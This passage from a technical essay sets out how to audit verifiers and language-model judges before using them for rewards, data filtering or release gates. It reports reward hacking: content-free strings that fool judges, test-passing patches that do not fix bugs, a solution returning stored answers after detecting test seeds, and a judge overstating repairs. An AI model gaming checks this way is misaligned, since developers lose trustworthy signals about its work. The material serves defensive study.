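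The method assumes that the verifiers' mistakes are independent of one another, given whether the output is correct. Suppose three verifiers judge 1,000 outputs, of which 500 are correct, 300 contain a plausible mistake and 200 contain an obvious one. All three verifiers accept the first two groups and reject the third. The method would then estimate that 800 outputs are correct and that every verifier is perfect, although each has an FPR of 0.6. More verdicts would not help, because the votes would be identical if all 800 accepted outputs were correct. The proof that a training record cannot reveal accepted errors uses a similar argument.

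The Hui-Walter method also requires the classifiers' errors to be independent, and each classifier must have the same two error rates in both populations. Outputs from an early and a late version of the generator would be convenient populations, but the FPR is likely to differ between them.

Language-model judges violate the independence assumption badly. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine judges from seven model families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as ground truth. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By the formula used for outputs from one prompt, the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes.

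All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 pairs, but independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The Dawid-Skene method was 70.7% accurate, slightly below the 72.0% of a plain majority vote, though it did slightly better than the vote on another dataset.

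Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. The three most strongly correlated pairs of judges each spanned two companies, and using only the best judge from each family reduced the panel's worth to 1.9 votes. Some sentence pairs were ambiguous, so the majority view was not always a matter of fact. But even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 votes. The panel included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models may behave differently.

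In self-play, the generator can make shared errors the main reason judges agree. After training in Zhou's experiment, judges from three model families tended to accept the same wrong answers, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.38. Two judges can agree more often than chance because both respond to correctness, or because both accept the same plausible mistakes. For the Qwen and Llama judges, responding to correctness adds c(1 − c) times the product of their J values, or about 0.0008, to the covariance of their verdicts. Accepting the same mistakes adds at least 0.033, about 40 times as much. A method that infers the truth from agreement would therefore mostly sort these answers by how convincing they look.

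### Errors in the reference labels

Answer keys and human labels also contain mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite error rates of 11% for the reference solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and about 20% for the labels in PRM800K, a set of judgements on steps in mathematical solutions. When researchers built a set of answers that were meant to be wrong, 16.4% were correct but had been misclassified because the reference answer was incomplete or the comparison with it had failed.

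Even rare labelling mistakes can greatly inflate the estimate of a low FPR. Suppose 900 of 1,000 outputs are correct, and the verifier accepts all of these and two of the 100 wrong ones, so its FPR is 2%. If the labellers wrongly mark 2% of the correct outputs as wrong, the verifier appears to have accepted 20 of 118 wrong outputs, an FPR of 17%.

Labellers who miss the same mistakes as the verifier have the opposite effect. If the verifier accepts 40 of the 100 wrong outputs and the labellers overlook 30 of those 40, the measured FPR is 10/70, or 14%, instead of 40%. This second error is more dangerous because it makes a bad verifier look safe. It is also plausible in self-play, where the generator's remaining mistakes may be the ones people find hardest to spot.

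High agreement between labellers does not rule out shared mistakes. In Xin's study, two people labelled the same 200 answers and agreed on every one. By the rule of three, their true disagreement rate was probably below 1.5%. But Xin considers perfect agreement unusual for such a task and warns that the labellers may have shared biases.

A common remedy is to re-examine every case where the label and the verdict differ. In the first example, this would find the 18 correct outputs that the labellers had marked wrong, but in the second it would miss all 30 overlooked errors, because the label and the verdict agree on them. A second expert should also check a random sample of the cases where they agree, especially accepted outputs labelled correct.

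## Tests to pass before the verifier is relied on

A labelled sample shows how often a verifier errs on the generator's current outputs, but those outputs will soon change if the generator trains on the verdicts. An audit therefore also has to search for errors an ordinary sample would miss. According to *No Free Checker*, researchers validate verifiers by their agreement with fixed labels, by the performance of the model trained on their scores, and by searching for inputs that the verifiers score wrongly. The trained model's performance can be measured only after training, which is too late to decide whether training is safe, so the six tests below use labels and searches.

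| Test | Output | Main cost | Failure it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the definition of correct and the threshold | Written rule, frozen configuration | Expert time | Error rates that describe a different task or verifier |
| 2. Label the current generator's outputs | FPR, FNR and J, with intervals | A few hundred labels | Common errors |
| 3. Submit outputs with no content | FPR for each string | Verifier calls | Acceptance of non-answers |
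| 4. Insert known errors | FPR for each kind of error | Verifier calls, some checking | Errors too rare to appear in the sample |
| 5. Judge other generators' outputs | Both rates for each generator | More labels | Reliance on one generator's habits |
| 6. Train generators against the frozen verifier | FPR against optimisation effort | Several training runs, more labels | Errors that a generator can learn to trigger |

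The order matters because later tests reuse earlier results. The fourth test, for example, uses outputs labelled correct in the second. Numbers marked "proposed" are suggestions, not published standards.

### Fixing the definition and the threshold

The developer first writes down what counts as correct, then freezes everything that can change a verdict: the verifier's version, its prompt, the program that extracts the answer, the treatment of unreadable replies and the threshold. Even small settings can change many verdicts. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same answers, all mathematically identical to the reference.

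The definition of "correct" matters just as much. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs in which unit tests act as the verifier. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote patches intended to pass the tests without fixing the bug, and Rajan ran each passing patch alongside the reference fix. On 11 tasks (22.4%), a passing patch behaved differently from the reference on at least one input. The difference appeared on an input described in the bug report on only four tasks (8.2%). A patch that differs elsewhere may be a valid alternative, so which figure is relevant depends on the definition.

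If the verifier gives scores, the developer should choose the threshold on one set of labelled outputs and measure the error rates on another. A threshold tuned to a sample will usually look better on that sample than on new outputs.

### Measuring both rates, prompt by prompt

The second test applies the sampling method from the previous section to outputs that the current generator produces with the settings training will use. The results should also include a breakdown by prompt type, because averages can hide prompts on which the verifier is especially unreliable.

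*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* shows how informative such a breakdown can be. Its audit sampled 16 programs per task from the model before any training and ran each one through both the original tests and the much larger extended suite. A task's leakiness was the share of programs passing the original tests that failed the extended ones, which is 1 minus the original tests' precision, with the extended tests as ground truth.

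The leakiness scores predicted where training would later reward false positives, with a rank correlation of 0.80 across 216 tasks. The correlations were 0.81 and 0.70 in two other model families. On tasks the audit had flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest. Repairing the 18 worst of the 250 test suites would have removed about half of the false positives.

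The audit did not predict harm, since the leaky rewards barely affected accuracy on held-out tasks. It also missed some leaks because it used only 16 samples, and the untrained model often passed the tests only once or twice on a hard task. Programs written during training exposed leaks in 74 tasks that had looked clean. A developer can therefore improve the audit with little extra work by adding outputs from training as they arrive.

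### Outputs with no content

A verifier can be tested without labels by giving it responses that contain no answer, since these are wrong whatever the question. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave a range of language-model judges ten such responses, including a blank space, a colon, the word "Solution" in four languages and "Let's solve this problem step by step." Each judge saw the question, the correct answer and the response, and every acceptance was a false positive. The table compares the results from five datasets with the judges' accuracy on VerifyBench, a standard test of answer checking.

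| Judge | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Average FPR, no content | Worst FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Master-RM-7B | 94.5% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o are almost equally accurate on ordinary answers, but Qwen accepts more than four times as many non-answers. An accuracy test would not have revealed this difference, because ordinary test sets contain few non-answers such as a lone colon. These judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about current models, but the test is easy to repeat on any judge.

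The weakness matters in training because a generator can easily find it, as happened in Zhao and colleagues' run that ended in "Thought Process:". Gupta and Joshi cite another experiment in which five of ten runs collapsed, mostly to empty outputs and within about 170 steps.

A proposed pass mark is that the verifier accepts none of the strings on any of 300 prompts, which puts the false positive rate (FPR) for each string below about 1%. The test should also include correct answers, because a verifier that rejects everything would pass without them. The smallest Qwen2.5 model had the lowest FPR in its family on these strings, but its verdicts hardly agreed with human judgement.

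### Inserting known errors

For the fourth test, the developer takes outputs labelled correct and makes each one wrong, for example by altering a number, reversing an inequality or deleting a necessary case. The verifier's acceptance rate for each kind of change is its false positive rate for that kind of error. Someone should check a sample of the changed outputs, since an edit sometimes leaves an answer correct. The developer also rewrites the same outputs in ways that keep them correct, and the verifier's rejection rate on these is its false negative rate.

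Testing a verifier on deliberately corrupted reference outputs can reveal weaknesses that attacks miss. Rajan did this with 40 automatic graders for scientific computing tasks, scaling values, shuffling rows or inserting invalid numbers. Five graders accepted clearly wrong results. One checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full marks even when the locations of the minima were missing. An AI agent had already spent up to an hour on each task trying to get wrong answers past the grader, but it didn't succeed on any of the four faulty graders it finished testing.

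Inserted errors can also give advance warning of how training will fail. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) studied a task whose reward can be computed exactly. The generator explains why an access-control policy allowed or blocked an action by citing the factors that determined the decision. There are ten possible factors and 124,416 possible situations, so a program can find every minimal set of factors that settles each decision. The exact reward is high when an explanation cites the relevant factors and few others.

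The researchers then degraded this verifier in seven ways. Before training, they tested most of the degraded versions on explanations of known quality, including ones padded with irrelevant factors. They measured the selection error, the probability that a verifier ranks the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counting as half. The table gives the results for five verifiers and the exact score of a 4-billion-parameter model after 150 training steps. The model scored 0.731 before training. Most rows have two runs.

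| What the verifier rewards | Selection error | Exact score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reward | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Exact reward, but some similar factors count as one | 0.03 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Exact reward, but each factor misread 15% of the time | 0.14 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Citing enough factors, with no penalty for extra ones | 0.21 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Naming the right decision, whatever the reasons | 0.50 | 0.714 |

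The model learned to pad its explanations when trained with the verifier that ignored extra factors, and the number of factors it cited rose from about six to eight. The verifier that checked only the decision gave every explanation the same reward, so the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps. Random misreading also lowered the score but did not lead to padding.

The outcome depends on more than selection error. Arunkumar and colleagues also considered whether a verifier's scores were too high or too low on average, and how often its rewards varied enough for a model to learn from them. Together these predicted the kind of failure. For the same amount of misranking, verifiers that scored too high did more than twice as much damage as those that scored too low.

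The size of the damage was much less predictable. On a second software implementation, the verifier that ignored extra factors did between 0.02 and 0.10 points of damage, versus 0.22 in the original runs. Five planned attempts to explain the difference did not fully succeed. A language-model judge with a selection error of 0.09 did no measurable harm in the only run that tested it. All the training used small models and explanations of this one kind.

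### Generators from outside the run

The verifier may have learned patterns specific to its own generator, so the fifth test uses outputs from other models, including a stronger one and one instructed to deceive. The test also uses outputs from earlier versions of the generator, because verifiers can lose the ability to detect errors they once caught.

The choice of attacker can change the result. When Rajan replaced Claude Sonnet 4 with the newer Sonnet 5.5, the share of tasks with a passing patch that behaved differently from the reference rose from 22.4% to an average of 57.8% over three runs. Each run found 28 or 29 such tasks, but together they found 35. Results should therefore be reported with the attacker and the number of attempts. The attacks and checks cost $14.36 in language model fees.

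Successful attacks need checking against ground truth, because an attacker may solve the task by accident. When Sonnet 5.5 could not see any of the reference fix, 31% of its passing patches were the reference fix. Rajan's first version reported 28.6% instead of 22.4% because it counted three tasks as successful attacks when their only passing patches were correct. Gupta and Joshi still cite a figure close to the uncorrected one.

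There is some evidence that weak tests also raise models' benchmark scores. Across 134 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, the solve rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could exploit than on other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of that gap arose because some of the other tasks were nearly impossible to pass, honestly or otherwise. A smaller gap remained after Rajan accounted for this, but the study did not train any models on the tasks.

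### Reporting error against effort

The last test is to freeze the verifier and train new generators against it. A sample of the outputs is labeled at regular intervals, by people or with an answer key, to plot the verifier's false positive rate (FPR) against the number of verdicts the generator has received. Suppose verifier A's FPR is 2% at the start, 3% after 100,000 verdicts and 60% after 500,000, while verifier B's is 10%, 12% and 15%. A is better for filtering a fixed dataset, but B is better for a long training run, which a single FPR measurement would not show.

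The curve must cover enough training. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in judges. Generators exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, so a 50-step test would have found none. A proposed minimum is twice as many verdicts as the planned training run will use. If that takes too much compute, a lighter first attack is to choose the highest-scoring output from larger and larger batches, though this cannot reveal errors that the untrained generator never makes.

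One run is not enough either. If half of runs would collapse, as in the experiment with empty outputs, the problem goes undetected half the time with a single run and 3% of the time with five. If only one run in five would collapse, it still goes undetected 33% of the time with five runs. Five runs is a proposed minimum for a verifier that will supply rewards, and they should differ in starting models and rewards as well as random seeds.

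### Retesting after a repair

Repairing a verifier that fails a test may introduce new errors. Rajan had a language model write extra unit tests to block the successful attacks. Of the 105 tests with a clear result, 65 (61.9%) rejected the reference fix, so they would have replaced false positives with false negatives. A language-model judge reported that the new tests had repaired seven of eight exploitable tasks, but when Rajan ran the tests, they had repaired only one. A repair should therefore be tested on both correct and wrong outputs, by running the code wherever possible.

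To train Master-RM-7B, the judge in the last row of their table, Zhao and colleagues cut 20,000 model-written answers down to their opening sentence, labelled them wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The new judge rejected nearly all the content-free strings, none of which appeared in the added examples, and remained accurate on ordinary answers. Other remedies were less reliable. Asking Qwen2.5-7B to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts raised its average false positive rate on grade-school mathematics from 12.8% to 87.6%.

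The retest should use new attacks as well as the old ones. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that researchers fine-tuned to reject known exploits. Average false positives during training fell from 655 to 42, but a new search found strings that the repaired judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

### Checks during training

Passing all six tests justifies starting a run, but the error rates can change once training begins. A hidden anchor, like the answer key in Zhou's self-play experiment, can detect these changes if no model is trained on its labels. It should include training prompts, which show whether the rewards are accurate, and held-out prompts, which show whether the generator is improving. Developers who repeatedly use the anchor to choose settings will gradually tune the system to it, so they should keep a second labelled set for the final audit.

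Exploitation of planted biases began after as few as 68 steps, so the proposed interval between checks is 50 steps or less. With 200 labelled outputs per check, the margin of error is about seven percentage points for an accuracy near 50%, and about ten for the difference between two checks. Using the same prompts for each check reduces this noise.

Occasional checks can reveal a problem without correcting it. In one of Egashira and colleagues' experiments, summarised by Gupta and Joshi, when a perfect verifier replaced the faulty one every tenth step, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing collapse required the perfect verifier every second step, and even then the generator kept producing the trigger.

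A second verifier that supplies no reward can check outputs more often than people can. If the training verifier accepts more and more outputs that the second one rejects, the developer should label some of them. Agreement between the two is much weaker evidence, because both may miss the same errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which a generator trained against one judge also learned to fool a stronger judge used as a proxy for ground truth.

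A more capable model is not necessarily a good second verifier. In an exploratory part of *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro tried to tell correct programs from wrong ones that had passed the tests. Their AUROC scores were 0.89 and 0.79 on programs written by a small model, but between 0.59 and 0.64 on programs the two models had written themselves, whichever model did the judging. The two sets of programs also differed in other ways, so the comparison is not clean, but it suggests testing the second verifier on the current generator's mistakes.

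The developer should write the stopping rule before training starts, when a rising reward cannot influence it. A proposed rule is to pause in either of these cases:

- Acceptance has risen at two checks in a row, by more than the margin of error, while accuracy on the anchor has not.
- The 95% interval for J includes zero or lies below it.

A rising false positive rate can mean that the generator has stopped making obvious mistakes, so it is not by itself a reason for pausing. After a pause, the developer returns to the last version of the generator from before the problem appeared and labels the outputs that caused it.

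Some events call for a new audit even if the checks look normal:

- a change to the verifier's model, prompt, threshold or supporting software
- a new generator, or new tools or longer outputs for the current one
- a new kind of task
- the release of a much stronger model that could serve as an attacker
- the discovery of an exploit in a similar verifier

The verifier changes constantly during self-play, so a full audit after every update is impractical. A program can still test each updated verifier on the content-free strings, the inserted errors and a store of old outputs, as long as the verifier never trains on them. The full audit can then happen at fixed intervals and before anyone uses the final verifier for another purpose.

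### Requirements for different uses

A verifier's errors have different consequences depending on whether it supplies rewards, selects training data or decides what reaches users. The pass marks in this table are all proposed.

| Use | What matters most | Proposed pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | Whether a generator can learn to trigger errors | J of at least 0.5 on current outputs, and no fall in accuracy in five frozen-verifier runs |
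| Data filter | The wrong share of the data kept | Upper 95% limit of 5% |
| Gate on release | The chance that a wrong output gets through | Upper 95% limit of 1% for the FPR, including on attacked outputs |

Training can work despite many random errors in the reward, so the frozen-verifier runs matter more than a very low FPR. Egashira and colleagues' trigger-phrase verifier had a J of about 0.85 and still caused a collapse.

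When a verifier filters training data, the next model trains on the errors it lets through. SWE-smith, a public dataset for training coding models, contains solutions that passed their tests. Rajan checked 873 that differed from the reference fix, and a language-model reviewer judged 6.9% of them wrong. One solution detected the random seeds used by the tests and returned stored answers. The share judged wrong was 5.4% in a second dataset and 2.3% in a third, with an upper limit of 4.4% for the third. Only the third would meet the proposed threshold, though its true share may be higher because the checks could miss errors.

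A much smaller share of errors can matter if the errors teach a strategy. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which 1.2% of the training examples showed a model cheating its tests. Two of the six models trained on this data began to cheat within 100 steps of later reinforcement learning. They also cite a verifier with 25% to 39% precision that helped when its verdicts adjusted the weight of votes but did harm when it removed answers. An unreliable verifier may therefore be safer as one input among several than as a strict filter.

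A release gate needs the lowest FPR because nothing after it catches mistakes. The FPR should be lower still where an error could injure someone or cost a lot of money. Retries also weaken a gate. If the FPR is 1%, a generator submits ten wrong outputs, and the verdicts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is almost 10%. The gate should therefore limit the number of attempts or send repeated failures to a person.

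### What to publish

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol for studies that train models on verifiers' rewards. The items most relevant to an audit are:

- the verifier's identity, version and answer-extraction settings, and the separate grader used for final results
- the FPR and FNR, or J with an interval, on the generator's own outputs at the start and end of training
- whether the errors are random or systematic, with false positives and false negatives tested separately
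- the results of adversarial tests, and the share of replies that the verifier could not process
- a ground-truth reward alongside the training reward, over several random seeds
- for training without labels, the accuracy of the rewards as well as of the majority answers

Few of the systems described earlier would meet the second item, which requires only two measurements. Developers should also publish the curve from the frozen-verifier test, along with the attackers used and the number of verdicts they received, and any test the verifier failed before it was repaired. The protocol does not include these additions, which are proposed here.

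### Scarce labels and undiscovered exploits

An audit needs far fewer labels than training would, which matters to developers who chose self-play because they lack labels. A run of 500 updates with 64 prompts each and eight outputs per prompt uses 256,000 verdicts, and 1,000 labels would cover 0.4% of them. The content-free test needs no labels, and the inserted-error test needs only a stock of correct outputs. Labels can also improve training. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of majority voting in which labeling 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose those problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

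The objection is stronger when labels can't be obtained, for instance because no expert can tell whether an output is correct. The developer can then run the audit on easier tasks with known answers, but has no direct evidence that the error rates carry over to the harder ones. That is a reason to keep a person or an independent check between the verifier and any important decision.

No finite audit can rule out an undiscovered exploit. A stronger attacker raised Rajan's figure from 22.4% to 57.8%, although the tests did not change. An audit can support a limited claim, such as "five generators, each given 500,000 verdicts, never pushed the FPR above 4%". A developer can compare that effort with the planned use and choose a shorter run, a stricter gate or closer monitoring if the margin looks too small. A failed test is more conclusive than a passed one, because a single reproducible exploit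 shows that the verifier is not ready.
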